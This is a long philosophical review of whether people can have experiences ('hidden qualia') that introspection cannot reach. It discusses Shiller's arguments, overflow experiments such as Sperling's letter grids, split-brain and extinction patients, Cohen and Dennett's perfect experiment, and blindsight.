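Like the mistake about colour in peripheral vision, this one runs the wrong way for hidden qualia. Another of Schwitzgebel's examples comes closer. In 2002, a group of philosophers of mind spent a week of a summer seminar in Santa Cruz discussing, among other things, whether thinking has a feel of its own, beyond any inner speech, mental images and emotions that go with it. At the end of the week, seventeen said that it does and eight disagreed. Suppose that the seventeen were right, and that the eight were not built differently. Then eight professional philosophers had been having a whole category of experience all their lives, had just spent a week looking for it, and had not found it. (If the eight were right, the seventeen had invented one.)

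Bayne thinks that Schwitzgebel proves less than he claims. He distinguishes singling out an experience from categorising it. You can pick out "that thing in the sky" without recognising it as a bird, and you can attend to a feeling without knowing whether it is boredom or irritation. Many of Schwitzgebel's examples seem to be failures to categorise. The philosophers in Santa Cruz may not have disagreed about what they found. Bayne suspects that their dispute may be largely verbal, because some people are willing to apply the term "phenomenal consciousness" to things unlike sights, sounds and pains, and others are not. People doing the playing card test correctly say that they can't make out the card clearly. Their mistake is a general belief about their vision that they already held before the test.

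Schwitzgebel and Bayne both accept that introspection does well in easy cases. Schwitzgebel concedes that it would be hard to go wrong about the look of a bright red object in good light, or about a vivid pain. He complains that assessing introspection only by such cases "rigs the game", and Bayne answers that using only the hard cases rigs it too. For hidden qualia, how often introspection fails matters less than whether it fails to single out an experience or miscategorises one it has found. A person with a hidden toothache would find nothing to categorise, rather than mistaking an ache for a tingle, and Schwitzgebel has few examples of this first kind of failure. One possible example is when his wife tells him that he is angry about being stuck with the dishes again. He sincerely looks for the anger and doesn't find it, but concludes afterwards that she was right and that there was "plenty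 of angry phenomenology" to discover. However, the evidence for the anger is his face, and an angry face might come from an emotion that he did not feel.

Bayne also gives a reason to trust some introspective judgements more than others. When you judge that you are having an experience of a red tomato, you are usually also ready to judge that there is a red tomato in front of you. He calls such introspective judgements scaffolded, and thinks they are more secure because they draw on two sources. A judgement about an imagined tomato has no such support, which may be why questions about mental imagery leave people so uncertain.

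Agreement between a person's judgements about her experience and about the world is less reassuring when she denies seeing something. A patient who reaches around an obstacle that she says she can't see will also say that she doesn't know of any obstacle. But both judgements may be cut off from the visual processing that guides her hand, in which case they are not independent and their agreement adds little.

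A more modest kind of hiddenness is easier to defend. Andrew Lee (2019), in *The Microstructure of Experience*, argues that an experience we can introspect may be made up of qualities that we can't. If you pinch your nose while eating a mango, part of the flavour disappears because smell was contributing to it, yet many people would say that the flavour is a single, simple quality. People with pain asymbolia, a condition caused by brain damage, say that they feel pain but don't find it unpleasant. The standard interpretation is that ordinary pain, though it seems simple, has a sensory part and an unpleasant part, which we learned from patients and not from attending to our own pains. In *Consciousness & Continuity*, Lee argues that introspection can't even settle whether an experience that seems smooth, such as hearing a pitch rise, is continuous or consists of tiny steps.

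Lee uses the mango and the asymbolia patients to argue against the idea that attending to an experience puts you in a position to know what it is made of. The examples do count against that idea, which has serious defenders. Philip Goff held that experience could not turn out to be quite different from how it appears in introspection (quoted in Roelofs 2020). But in both examples, people know that they are tasting something or feeling pain. Lee regards the examples as borderline and says we don't yet have the tools to find out whether experience has a structure that is fully beyond introspection.

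### Five kinds of hidden qualia

In his other argument that hidden qualia exist, the argument from varieties, Shiller describes five kinds that people might have. He argues that if each is somewhat likely, it is quite likely that we have at least one.

Remote qualia would come from parts of the brain that work largely independently of the cortex, the outer layer that scientists usually associate with consciousness. Shiller's main candidate is the cerebellum, which takes up about a tenth of the brain's volume and contains at least half of its neurons. It uses information about limb position, muscle tension and balance to help direct movement. Shiller thinks the case for experience in the cerebellum is about as strong as the case for experience in a simple vertebrate. Since the cerebellum has few connections to the parts of the cortex that form beliefs, we wouldn't know about any feelings it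 produced. But if the reason for believing in cerebellar feelings is that fish have feelings, we can't then use cerebellar feelings to defend the evidence for consciousness in fish.

The two hemispheres of the cortex process much of the same information, and Shiller thinks each produces its own experiences when a surgeon cuts the connection between them. If each also produces its own experiences in an intact brain, you may have two nearly identical headaches whenever you think you have one. He calls such experiences duplicate qualia.

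Neurons also fire at random. Shiller wonders whether this produces the equivalent of the crackle on a radio, which he calls qualia static. A well-functioning introspective faculty would filter it out. We might also have qualia during sleep that we cannot introspect, since the neurons that produce experience by day stay active at night, while the mechanisms of introspection may shut down along with those of memory. Finally, David Chalmers has described the sense of self as a "background hum", and Shiller asks whether there could be other constant qualia that we never notice because they carry no new information.

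Shiller gives no numbers, saying only that the probability of each kind is "not too small". Suppose each has a probability of 10%. If the five are independent, as Shiller assumes, the chance that we have none of them is 0.9⁵, or about 59%, so the chance that we have at least one is about 41%.

But independence is doubtful. All five kinds require that neurons can produce a felt quality without any connection to introspection. If they can't, all five fail together. Some of the kinds also depend on one another, as when Shiller suggests that static might be among the things we experience in deep sleep. So suppose that there is a one in two chance that neurons can produce unconnected qualia at all and that, if they can, each kind has a 20% chance. Each kind taken alone still has a 10% chance, but the chance of at least one is now half of 67%, or 34%. The difference grows as we add more kinds:

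| Number of kinds | Independent, 10% each | Shared condition (50%), then 20% each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 19% | 18% |
| 5 | 41% | 34% |
| 10 | 65% | 45% |

Shiller says there are surely many other possible sources of hidden qualia. If these sources were independent, enough of them would make hidden qualia almost certain. With the shared condition, however, the probability of hidden qualia cannot exceed 50%, no matter how many sources he lists. Listing more therefore does little to settle the disagreement, which is mostly about the condition.

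In any case, the 41% is not the chance that a person is wrong when she says she saw nothing. A duplicate quale occurs only alongside one she can introspect, so it gives no reason to doubt her when she reports no experience at all. Static is not an experience of anything, and constant qualia are present whether or not there is an obstacle. Only remote qualia and sleep qualia would be relevant to the human cases behind the discount argument, and the figure for two kinds is under 20% on either assumption. Even these would matter only if the hidden experience were connected with the task the person was performing.

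### Can we know that we have none?

It might seem reasonable to disbelieve in hidden qualia if nobody has shown that they exist. Shiller considers a defense of this view, which he adapts from the debate over whether we could know about qualia that had no effects on our brains. Chalmers argued that we could, because having an experience itself justifies the belief that one is having it. On his view, our relation to our own qualia, which philosophers call acquaintance, is so close that the belief needs no other support. Perhaps acquaintance also justifies the belief that we have no qualia beyond the ones we notice, provided that this is true.

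Shiller argues that this would make justification far too easy. Suppose you have sixteen kinds of constant qualia, and you believe this because you like the number sixteen. Your belief is true and about your own experience, but it is only a lucky guess.

He also uses an argument from Ernest Sosa, which he illustrates with an array of grey dots. You look for a few seconds at the array, which has no dot of a certain shade. You have the whole array in view, so you are acquainted with an experience that contains no such dot. But you aren't justified in believing that the shade is missing until you go through the dots and check.

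Philosophers have made several suggestions about what is needed, besides the experience itself, to justify an introspective belief. Sosa suggests that the belief must come from a reliable introspective mechanism. But in a world where every hen has forty-eight speckles, someone could reliably judge that a hen looks forty-eight-speckled even if she couldn't tell forty-eight from forty-seven. If our disbelief in hidden qualia is reliable, that could be the same kind of luck. Richard Feldman requires attention to the relevant feature of the experience, and others require a special kind of acquaintance that Shiller thinks is closely related to attention. Although you can attend to a hen's speckles one by one, you can't attend to your cerebellum and notice that it feels nothing.

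Chalmers later proposed that acquaintance directly supports only beliefs that contain the experience they are about. This does not help either, because a belief that an experience is absent can't contain that experience. Chalmers also says that people can be mistaken when they believe they are not having a given kind of experience.

Shiller is right that acquaintance doesn't rule out hidden qualia, but something else might. It can be reasonable to believe that something doesn't exist without having looked everywhere for it. For example, it is reasonable to believe that no mountain contains a sleeping dragon, even though no one has searched the inside of every mountain.

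### Parsimony

We have no reason to believe in the dragon because it would explain nothing. Hidden qualia are similar, since we don't currently need them to explain what we introspect or any experimental result. Shiller mentions this objection only when discussing constant qualia, and says that parsimony is usually a fairly weak consideration.

The objection is strong against constant qualia and static, because the only argument for them is that we would not notice them if we had them. It is weaker where we already have a theory of what produces experience. Suppose a certain kind of processing in the visual cortex seems to be enough for visual experience, and we find the same processing somewhere introspection doesn't reach. To deny that there is experience there, we would have to add a condition to the theory, so the theory with hidden qualia would be simpler. Shiller makes the related point,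 in his conversation with Open Philanthropy, that if there are no hidden qualia, then some highly sophisticated processing in the human brain is not enough to produce experience, and we would like to know what is missing.

We could better judge which theory is simpler if we could test them. McKilliam (2025), in *Explanation, Understanding, and the Methodological Problem in Consciousness Science*, warns that our limited access to consciousness may make it hard to decide between them. Experimenters cannot just ask people whether the processing feels like anything, because the theories disagree about whether people can tell.

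### Theories that leave no room for hidden qualia

Higher-order theorists say that the missing element is a representation of the state itself. In *Qualities and Consciousness*, David Rosenthal (2023) agrees with Shiller that we are often unaware of the qualities of our perceptions, but he denies that we feel those qualities when we are unaware of them. For Rosenthal, a mental quality is a property of a perceptual state that enables us to tell one stimulus from another, such as scarlet from crimson, and it can do so whether or not we are conscious of it.

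Rosenthal cites an experiment by Diana Raffman. She showed people pairs of coloured patches that were either identical or differed too little for them to consciously tell apart. When they judged a pair to be the same, she asked them to adjust a disc until its colour matched both patches. As the wavelengths of the patches increased over the series, their disc settings rose more or less in step, even though they had just said the patches in each pair were the same. Rosenthal concludes that their perceptions differed in quality in ways they were not conscious of.

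Shiller could instead say that the patches perhaps did look slightly different to these people, but the difference was too small to affect their judgement. Both descriptions are consistent with the experiment's finding that their brains registered a difference. Rosenthal has a theoretical reason for preferring his own. He argues that if feeling is built into every mental quality, we can say nothing informative about what such qualities are, whereas he can define them by their role in telling things apart. This is an advantage, but a critic may answer that he has explained how we distinguish colours without explaining how they look.

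Higher-order theories may also leave a slight possibility of hidden qualia. They exclude hidden qualia only if introspection can use the representation that makes a state conscious. If part of the brain could represent its own states without affecting the person's beliefs, a higher-order theorist might have to accept that those states were felt.

In the same conversation with Open Philanthropy, Shiller described a scenario that would rule out all five kinds of hidden qualia. Suppose that experience requires a model of oneself, that introspection works by connecting whatever one is attending to with that model, and that this connection causes there to be something it is like to see or hear the thing. Introspection would then be part of how experiences come about, so no experience could lie beyond it. Nobody has shown that experience works like this, but anyone who gives the scenario a serious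 chance should assign a correspondingly lower probability to the condition that all five kinds share.

Illusionists reject hidden qualia for a more radical reason. Keith Frankish, in *Illusionism as a Theory of Consciousness*, holds that phenomenal consciousness is an illusion and that the task is to explain why it seems to exist. Suppose this seeming consists only in our dispositions to make certain judgments about ourselves. If someone with a damaged tooth has no disposition to judge that she has a toothache, then nothing is left that would make it seem that she feels pain. The damage may still affect how she chews, but on this view she has no hidden pain.

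An illusionist can also use Shiller's argument against qualia. If believing in qualia commits us to the possibility of agony that the sufferer could never discover, perhaps we should stop believing in them. Shabasson (2024), in *Having Experience and Knowing Experience*, goes further and argues that every realist account of phenomenal consciousness is incoherent. He sorts these accounts by whether our knowledge of an experience can be mistaken, and by whether either the experience or the knowledge can occur without the other. Shiller allows both mistakes and experiences that their subject doesn't know about, so his view is among the targets. But the argument also applies to anyone who thinks that an ordinary toothache has a felt quality, so illusionism doesn't help people who want to keep ordinary qualia and reject only the hidden ones.

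The question may also have no answer. Papineau thinks that our concept of consciousness is too vague to settle whether it picks out states that the mind represents or merely states that receive a simpler kind of attention, since human reports would fit both. If so, some states that the mind does not represent might be neither definitely felt nor definitely unfelt. In *Illusionism and A Posteriori Physicalism; No Fact of the Matter*, Brown and Papineau similarly claim that illusionists and physicalists who accept that consciousness exists agree entirely about what the world contains, and that there is no fact about which side is right. However, *Papineau on the vagueness of phenomenal concepts* (2006) identifies several problems in Papineau's argument for this vagueness and concludes that it fails.

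### Whose experience would it be?

Another objection, which applies even if experience can occur without introspection, is that what an experience is like must be what it is like *for someone*. Bayne asks us to suppose that there are experiences in early visual processing, for example when the brain works out that a shirt is the same colour in sun and shade. You could not attend to these experiences, compare them with others or wish they would stop. Bayne finds it very plausible that they would be nothing to you. At best, they would belong to some part of your visual system.

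Bayne considers a possible counterexample, the unnoticed hum of a refrigerator. You can't attend to how the hum sounds when unnoticed, because attention would change the experience. But he thinks you can still tell such background experiences apart from one another and from whatever you are attending to. If you couldn't, he sees no reason to say they were at the margins of your consciousness rather than outside it.

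Lee uses an analogy to explain how a quality could contribute to your experience without your being able to pick it out. When several transparent photographs are laid on top of one another, you see a single image and can't make out the layers, but each layer affects how the image looks. Lee adds that such hidden structure does not require extra subjects of experience. The layers all belong to one image, just as sights and sounds all belong to one person's experience.

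The comparison works well for the flavour of a mango but less well for a strictly hidden toothache. If someone removes one of the photographs, you can see that the image has changed, but if someone removed a strictly hidden toothache, introspection would not lead you to believe that anything had changed. Lee, like Schwitzgebel, distinguishes two senses of "appear". How things appear to you can mean either what your experience is like or what you are inclined to judge. The meanings of the words allow the first to change while the second stays the same. But it is hard to say what would make the lost pain yours, rather than just a pain that occurred inside your head.

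Bayne's argument leaves open that there would be pain, because it may show only that the pain would belong to a conscious subsystem of your brain and not to you.

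## Can experiments reveal experience that subjects cannot report?

Some brain injuries cause extinction, a condition in which people can see an object on their left only if nothing on their right competes with it. Block's *Consciousness, accessibility, and the mesh between psychology and neuroscience* discusses G.K., a patient with extinction whose brain Geraint Rees and colleagues scanned. When a face appeared on his left and another object on his right, G.K. identified the object on the right and said he did not see the face. Yet his fusiform face area, a region of the temporal lobe that is active when people see or imagine faces, responded to that face almost as strongly as to faces he said he saw.

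Block distinguishes three readings of this result. G.K. may have experienced the face but not known that he did, because he could not attend to it. Activity in the face area may be only part of what makes an experience one of a face rather than of a house, and the other part may have been missing. Or that activity may be all that makes the difference, but G.K. lacked some background condition that every experience needs. Block remarks that nobody supposes a face area kept alive in a bottle would have experiences of faces. G.K. experienced the face only on the first reading, but on all three we would expect him to say that he saw no face, so asking him again would not help us choose between them.

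If the first reading is right, his experience was nearly hidden in the strict sense. While there was an object on his right, trying harder would not have revealed the face to him, but he could have reported the face if someone had removed the object.

Scientists learned what they know about the face area from people who could report what they saw and whose brains had working machinery for cognitive access. That knowledge doesn't settle whether G.K. experienced the face. If the machinery for access is part of what an experience is, he did not. If it only allows people to use and report their experiences, he may have. Block calls this the methodological puzzle of consciousness research.

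### Letters, rectangles and overflow

Block tries to make progress on the puzzle using experiments on people who can report much of what they see. In 1960, George Sperling showed people a grid of letters, such as three rows of four, for a twentieth of a second. They said they could see all or almost all of the letters, but they could name only about four. In other trials, Sperling played a high, medium or low tone just after the letters disappeared, to indicate whether people should name the top, middle or bottom row. They could then name all or almost all of the letters in that row. They didn't know which row it would be until the letters had gone, so detailed information about every row must have outlasted the display.

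Landman, Spekreijse and Lamme did something similar in 2003 with eight rectangles arranged around a dot. People saw the rectangles for half a second, then a blank screen, then eight rectangles again. A line pointed to one of them, and people had to say whether that rectangle had changed its orientation. From their answers, corrected for guessing, the experimenters estimated how many orientations people had retained:

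| When the line appeared | Rectangles retained, out of 8 |
|---|---|
| With the first display | Almost 8 |
| During the blank, up to 1.5 seconds after the first display | Between 6 and 7 |
| With the second display | 4 |

When a line appeared during the blank, there was no rectangle on the screen for it to point at, yet people did almost as well as when they had known from the start which rectangle mattered. The second display then seems to have destroyed much of what they had retained.

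In 2008, Sligte and colleagues used displays of up to 32 shapes to test whether this memory was only an afterglow in the eye. A flash of light just after the shapes vanished removed the extra benefit that high-contrast shapes get from lingering activity in the retina. A flash about a second later had no effect, but a patterned image at that point cut people's memory to about the usual four shapes. The longer-lasting memory therefore depends on the cortex. It still held about 16 of 32 shapes late in the blank period.

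Visual working memory, which keeps what we have seen available for thought and speech, holds about four items. Block concludes that visual experience holds more than this, and so "overflows" cognitive access. On his account, people experience the particular shape of every letter but can name only the few that reach working memory before the rest fade.

Block then argues that the brain's organisation would explain this. Regions at the front control working memory, while the activity most closely tied to visual experience is at the back. Groups of neurons at the back compete, and the winners trigger activity at the front, but some losers are nearly as strong. For example, when Kouider and colleagues had people search for a word in capitals and ignore everything else, a lower-case word strongly activated their visual areas without triggering the same kind of activity at the front. Suppose that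 strong activity at the back is enough for experience, provided that it includes signals looping from later visual areas to earlier ones and forward again. Then experience can hold more than four items, because many groups can be strong at the back when only a few trigger activity at the front. If experience also required the frontal activity, we would lose this explanation. Block takes this fit between the psychology and the neuroscience as a reason to think that the machinery of access is not part of experience. He adds that if the activity in G.K.'s face area involved such loops, we would have evidence that G.K. had an experience he could not know about in the circumstances.

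An experience of an unnamed letter in Sperling's grid would be unreported but not hidden, because the person could have named that letter if the right tone had sounded. Block accepts that each letter is accessible in this sense. His argument also relies on people's introspective judgement that they see all the letters, whereas a strictly hidden experience would produce no such judgement. Overflow therefore supports hidden qualia only indirectly. If it shows that activity at the back of the brain is enough for experience, the same kind of activity might also produce experience where no cue could make it reportable.

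The argument also depends on overflow being real. Someone who thinks that people experience only about four letters in detail can reject Block's explanation of the extra capacity without offering another, because on that view there is none to explain.

### Did people see all the letters?

Block's critics accept that detailed information about the whole grid survives for a moment, but deny that people experience all of it. Cohen and Dennett argue in *Consciousness cannot be separated from function* that people are conscious of a few letters and aware that there are others they have not identified. The identities of those others remain in an unconscious store until the tone directs attention to them. On this view, called the generic reading, you might experience something as a letter without experiencing it as a K. A related view, partial awareness, is that people experience fragments or some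 features of an item without the rest, such as a colour without a shape.

Stanislas Dehaene and colleagues call information "preconscious" when it is not yet conscious but is strong enough to become so as soon as someone attends to it. They think people mistake such information for something they already experience because it is there whenever they check, just as someone might believe a refrigerator light is always on because it is on whenever they open the door. Block answers that people say they see the whole grid even when nobody asks them to name any letters, and that learning about the supposed illusion doesn't make it go away. He also objects to calling these states preconscious just because people can't report them, since whether an unreported state can be conscious is the question at issue.

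People sometimes overestimate how much they see. McConkie and Rayner tracked readers' eyes and altered the text everywhere except in a small area around the word each reader was looking at, and the readers still thought the whole page was normal. In a version of Sperling's task, de Gardelle and colleagues replaced some letters with letter-like shapes, and people still claimed to have seen only letters. A general impression of seeing everything is therefore not a reliable sign that someone experienced each letter in detail. But these results are not decisive against Block, because people could have experienced a shape without noticing that it wasn't a real letter.

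It is unclear whether most people have the impression that Block describes. In *Is the phenomenological overflow argument really supported by subjective reports?*, Cova, Gaillard and Kammerer found that the claim rested on anecdotes and a few older publications. They repeated Sperling's basic task with 50 people and asked them what they had seen. Participants correctly named 4.2 of the 12 letters on average. Only 16 to 20%, depending on the stage of the experiment, chose a description in which they had seen every letter in detail. When they later had to choose between two theories of their experience, 22% chose overflow and 72% chose an alternative in which they saw only some of the letters or saw some only vaguely.

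About two thirds of these participants said they had seen letters in detail that they failed to report. However, on average, people said they had seen only about one more letter in detail than they named, and most of those who described such a gap said they had read the extra letters and then forgotten them. Forgetting a letter after identifying it is not evidence of experience without access.

Cova and colleagues also repeated the rectangle experiment, with 29 people. Participants said they had seen all the rectangles in detail on only 2 to 15% of trials. When there were eight rectangles and the cue came during the blank, they retained the orientations of almost six, more than they said they had seen in detail. The timing of the cue affected how well they did but had no significant effect on what they said they saw.

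This is awkward for Block, who accepts people's descriptions of their experience unless there is evidence against them. A believer in hidden qualia could say that people experienced more orientations than they realised. But the extra orientations might equally have been stored unconsciously, and someone who no longer trusts people's descriptions can't use them to decide between these explanations.

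### Later tests of overflow

Researchers have tried to get around the limits of report by asking about a whole display rather than each item in it. In *We See More Than We Can Report* (2014), Bronfman and colleagues showed people coloured letters and told them in advance which row they would have to remember. People could also judge whether the colours in the other rows were varied or similar, about as well as for the row they were attending to. In a follow-up, people did better than chance only if they said they had seen the colours at least partially, which suggests that the judgements relied on something conscious.

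But people can see that a crowd is colourful without seeing the colour of each coat. When Ward, Bear and Scholl (2016) gave participants more detailed response options, participants very rarely said that they had clearly perceived the individual colours. The experimenters also changed the colours of individual letters during the task while keeping the overall variety the same, and nobody noticed until the experimenters told them afterwards. Phillips (2015) draws the "sobering moral" that we still don't know how to move beyond naive introspection in deciding how rich ordinary experience is. He had suggested in *Perception and Iconic Memory* (2011) that a cue might affect the experience it is supposed to probe. If hearing the tone changes how the letters look, success after the tone doesn't show how they looked before it.

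*Iconic versus working memory metacognition to evaluate the richness of perception* (Comay, Solovey and Barttfeld, 2025) compared how well people could judge the accuracy of their own answers when using iconic memory and when using working memory. The researchers showed 101 people a ring of letters for a quarter of a second, then asked where a particular letter had been. The question came either a quarter of a second later, when brief, large-capacity iconic memory was still available, or eight seconds later, when people had to rely on working memory. The researchers varied the number of letters so that people were right about half the time in both conditions.

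People could cope with more letters when the question came early, as overflow theorists would expect. But their confidence was a better guide to whether they were right when the question came late. Comay and colleagues infer that the early memory contains less consciously accessible information, and count this against the view that experience is rich and detailed. The result is evidence against the view that people can introspect all that detail. It is weaker evidence about hidden qualia, because Comay and colleagues treat people's ability to judge their own accuracy as a sign of consciousness, and a hidden experience might not improve that ability.

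The dispute is still open in 2026. *Reappraising intuitions about consciousness* (Kim and Chong, 2026) favours partial awareness. It cites an experiment in which people looking at several faces at once noticed the loss of coarse features but not of fine detail, which suggests that they had been aware of each face only in part. However, *Is Rich Phenomenology Fragmented?* (Yang, 2025) argues that the results cited for fragmentary experience may also be compatible with rich experience. *Irrelevance-Induced Agnosia* (Berlinger, Goldstein and Eitam, 2026) describes failures to report salient features of objects in plain view. Such failures might come from a limit on experience or from a limit on what happens to it afterwards, as might the failure of Sperling's subjects to name all the letters they were shown.

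### What happens when surgeons divide the brain?

In split-brain patients, a part of the brain that cannot speak can sometimes answer in another way. To control severe epilepsy, surgeons cut the corpus callosum, the main bundle of fibres connecting the two hemispheres. Each hemisphere then receives visual information mainly from the opposite side of space and controls the opposite hand, and in most people the left hemisphere controls speech. *No disconnection syndrome after near-complete callosotomy* (Bekir, Hopf and colleagues, 2025) describes what happens when such a patient sees the word "hot" on the left and "dog" on the right. He says that he saw only "dog", but when asked to use his left hand to draw what he saw, he draws a fire, and he never reports or draws a hot dog.

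If the right hemisphere experienced the word "hot", the patient's spoken denial missed an experience. Roger Sperry, who pioneered this research, thought that each hemisphere had its own stream of consciousness. Michael Gazzaniga, who worked with him, at first also held that the operation left patients with two separate conscious minds. He later gave the central role to "the interpreter", a left-hemisphere system that makes up a coherent story about whatever the person does. In one case, a patient's left hand picked a picture of a shovel to go with a snow scene that only the right hemisphere had seen. His left hemisphere had seen a chicken claw, and he explained the choice by saying that you need a shovel to clean out the chicken shed. *Hemispheric disparity theory* presents Gazzaniga's emphasis on one central system as an attempt to avoid two conflicting conscious experiences. In his 2018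 book *The Consciousness Instinct*, however, he traces consciousness to many modules distributed around the brain, which again allows for experience in the right hemisphere.

In 2017, Yair Pinto and colleagues found that two split-brain patients could report whether and where something had appeared anywhere in their visual field, equally well by speaking or by using either hand. This challenged the textbook account, on which the speaking hemisphere should have almost no information about the left side. The same patients could not compare a shape on the left with one on the right. Pinto and colleagues concluded that split-brain surgery divides perception but not consciousness.

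Pinto, Villa and colleagues (2023), in *Visual integration across fixation*, also argue that automatic processes are split while conscious ones remain unified. Their patient performed at chance when judging whether shapes on opposite sides matched, yet was very confident in his answers. When the task forced him to work more deliberately, some information passed between the hemispheres.

But information can cross between the hemispheres without anyone having a unified experience. Smaller connections between them often survive the operation, and one hemisphere can pick up clues from what the other makes the body do. The review *Split-Brain* also notes that surgeons cut different fibres in different patients. Researchers have studied relatively few of these patients.

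Bekir and colleagues show how much a small difference in surgery can matter. They compared three patients whose surgeons had cut the whole corpus callosum with a fourth, BT, who still had about a centimetre of it at the back. The first three showed the usual signs of disconnection. BT did not, even on tests of touch, which should have depended on fibres he had lost. The researchers first tested him almost six years after his operation, so his brain had had time to reorganise. They define unity as the absence of these behavioural signs. This definition concerns whether the hemispheres share information and leaves open how many subjects of experience there are.

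If there really are two streams of consciousness after a complete cut, then a conscious subsystem can exist alongside the person who speaks, and what that person says does not cover all the experiences in her brain. This would support hidden subjects more than hidden qualia in Shiller's sense, because the right hemisphere has its own access to what it sees and can report it with the left hand. Shiller, who accepts that these patients have two conscious subjects, told Open Philanthropy that the corpus callosum just happens to be an easy bundle to cut, and that other cuts might reveal more subjects.

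It is less clear whether the cut reveals a second subject or creates one. Sawing a bar magnet in half produces two magnets, but that doesn't show that there were two before. Shiller suggests that the hemispheres run in synchrony until they receive different information, which is the idea behind duplicate qualia. This would explain why nobody notices two subjects in an ordinary brain, but so would there being only one.

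Two streams of consciousness would not show that simple processes are conscious either. The right hemisphere is half of a human cortex and can recognise objects, guide a hand and, in some patients, understand words. If we learned that it has experiences, we would have a reason to stop treating speech as necessary for consciousness. We would still learn little about whether habituation or a reflex in a severed spinal cord involves experience, because these processes are far simpler.

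### Cohen and Dennett's perfect experiment

Cohen and Dennett think that science could never investigate experience without access. In what they call the perfect experiment, which is imaginary, surgeons isolate the parts of a man's visual cortex that process colour, leaving the activity inside them unchanged but cutting off its effects on the rest of the brain. His other visual areas are intact, so when he looks at a red apple, he recognises it as an apple but says that he sees no colour. If red used to excite him, it no longer does, because that would require the colour areas to affect the rest of his brain.

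If the right activity in visual areas is enough for experience, as Block supposes, then the man is experiencing red, however sincerely he denies it. Cohen and Dennett ask what could count against such a theory if his denial doesn't. They conclude that any theory that separates experience from functions such as attention, memory and decision-making cannot be confirmed or refuted, and so is not scientific.

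They also consider whether the colour areas might have an experience of their own. Attaching a loudspeaker to these areas would produce no reports, because they can't choose a thought and put it into words. Connecting them to machinery that can do this might produce reports of red, but Cohen and Dennett would say that the colour became conscious only when it was connected to the right functions. Memory would not settle the matter either. Block recalls Hilary Putnam's thought experiment in which surgeons repair a split brain and the patient then says he remembers seeing something he had earlier denied seeing. He might be remembering a real experience, or the repair might have given him a false memory.

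The thought experiment does show that no report could reveal a strictly hidden experience, but no report could reveal its absence either. The man would deny seeing red whether or not he had a hidden experience, so his denial can't confirm Cohen and Dennett's view over Block's. They can reply that Block's view is the one that adds something undetectable to the world. That is an argument from parsimony, and the perfect experiment doesn't strengthen it.

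A theory can also be testable even if some of its consequences can't be checked. Block's example is water so far away that light from it could never reach us. We can know what that water is like because we have studied water here and have no reason to think its nature depends on our observing it. Block admits the comparison is imperfect, because we start out certain that water molecules don't depend on our access to them, but we aren't certain of this about experience. Cohen and Dennett can therefore reasonably ask for evidence from cases we can check.

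### Evidence without a direct report

Block proposes using inference to the best explanation, with reports as only part of the evidence. He compares the problem to finding measurement errors, which scientists can do even though it requires further measurements. For example, they measure the moon's diameter in several ways, model how each method could go wrong, and test those models until everything fits together. Reports of experience could be treated similarly. A good theory might explain most of them and also why some are wrong.

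For this to work, the evidence for the theory has to come from people who can report their experiences. Some of the best evidence concerns V5, an area that processes motion. Stimulating it with a magnetic pulse can make people see moving flashes of light. Pascual-Leone and Walsh found that if they also stimulated an earlier visual area, V1, about a twentieth of a second later, people said the flashes were mostly stationary. That delay fits the time signals take to travel back from V5 to V1, which suggests that seeing motion depends on a loop between the two. Damage to the frontal lobes, by contrast, does not seem to make colours or lights look dimmer. A theory on which visual loops produce experience could explain both findings. But the findings don't rule out a theory on which experience also needs some small contribution from the front of the brain, and the two theories might differ only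 in what they imply about people like G.K. Block himself allows that it may be reasonable to doubt whether the method works for consciousness at all, because nobody can explain why a given brain state feels the way it does.

No-report experiments can make such theories easier to compare. They often use binocular rivalry, in which each eye is shown a different picture, such as a face and a house. People see the face for a few seconds, then the house, then the face again, although the pictures don't change. In 2014, Frässle and colleagues worked out what people were seeing from their eye movements and pupil size, without asking them to press a button. When people did not have to report the switches, frontal activity linked to the switches largely disappeared, while activity further back remained. Some of the brain activity that had been attributed to experience was apparently due to reporting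 it.

But these people could have said what they saw if anyone had asked, and they may have been thinking about it anyway. Such experiments can separate experience from the act of reporting, but they don't remove access. The eye movements are informative only because they match what people say they see on other occasions. Kim and Chong make the general point that researchers have to validate such measures against more familiar ones. If a hidden experience left the same trace in the eyes, we would still have to decide whether the trace indicated experience or only visual processing.

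A 2006 study by Adrian Owen and colleagues has a similar limit. Their patient met the criteria for a vegetative state, but when they asked her to imagine playing tennis or walking around her house, her brain responded as a healthy person's would. Block thinks this is as good a sign of consciousness as an outward action. If so, the scan detected experience in someone who could not report it. But the test worked because she could understand a request and carry it out in her mind, which suggests that she had access to her own thoughts and lacked only a way to express them.

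Reaching G.K.'s case would require something like a search for a natural kind, a category such as water whose members share an underlying nature. Scientists would look for the kind of brain state that occurs when people confidently report an experience, then check whether the same kind occurs when they can't report one. Whether the machinery of access is part of that kind is the question at issue, so Block proposes leaving it open at first and using the evidence to decide where the kind's boundary lies. The reported and unreported cases would look like one kind if activity in visual areas had much the same character and effects with or without access, and like two if access transformed that activity.

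Sergent and Dehaene asked people to rate how visible a word was when it followed soon after another target, and people mostly rated it as either fully visible or completely invisible. Block explains this by proposing that groups of neurons at the front of the brain compete and either win or lose, with little in between. Access would then be all or nothing, while activity at the back of the brain would be strong whether those neurons won or lost.

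Even a clear match between G.K.'s brain and the brains of people who report faces might not show that he experienced the face. In Phillips and Block's *Debate on Unconscious Perception*, Block says that seeing is a natural kind, with conscious and unconscious seeing as sub-kinds. On that view, G.K. might share a kind with people who report faces just because he sees the face unconsciously. To show that he experienced it, researchers would have to find a narrower kind that excludes unconscious seeing. The loops in visual areas are a candidate, since masking a picture weakens them and also makes people say they didn't see it. But this is evidence that the loops are the mark of experience only if we assume that people who say they didn't see a masked picture had no experience of it.

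## Is perception without reported awareness really unconscious?

People sometimes respond correctly to things they say they did not see. Most researchers conclude that perception can be unconscious, a view that *How (not) to underestimate unconscious perception* describes as the current orthodoxy. The discount argument relies on the same conclusion. But whether someone says "I saw nothing" depends on how sure she thinks she has to be, as well as on what she experienced.

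### Blindsight

In blindsight, people with damage to the primary visual cortex (V1, the first part of the cortex to receive signals from the eyes) respond to things in a part of their visual field where they say they are blind. The most studied patient, GY, lost nearly all of V1 in the left half of his brain after a traffic accident when he was eight, and he says he lost all vision to his right. When Stoerig and Barth flashed a bright white spot on his right and told him to press a button if he saw something, he hardly ever pressed it.

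GY does much better when experimenters make him guess. They may present two successive intervals, with a stimulus in only one, and ask him which one contained it. Or they may ask which way something moved, and for some stimuli he gets the direction right almost every time. Most theorists have concluded that people can make deliberate choices about things they do not consciously see at all.

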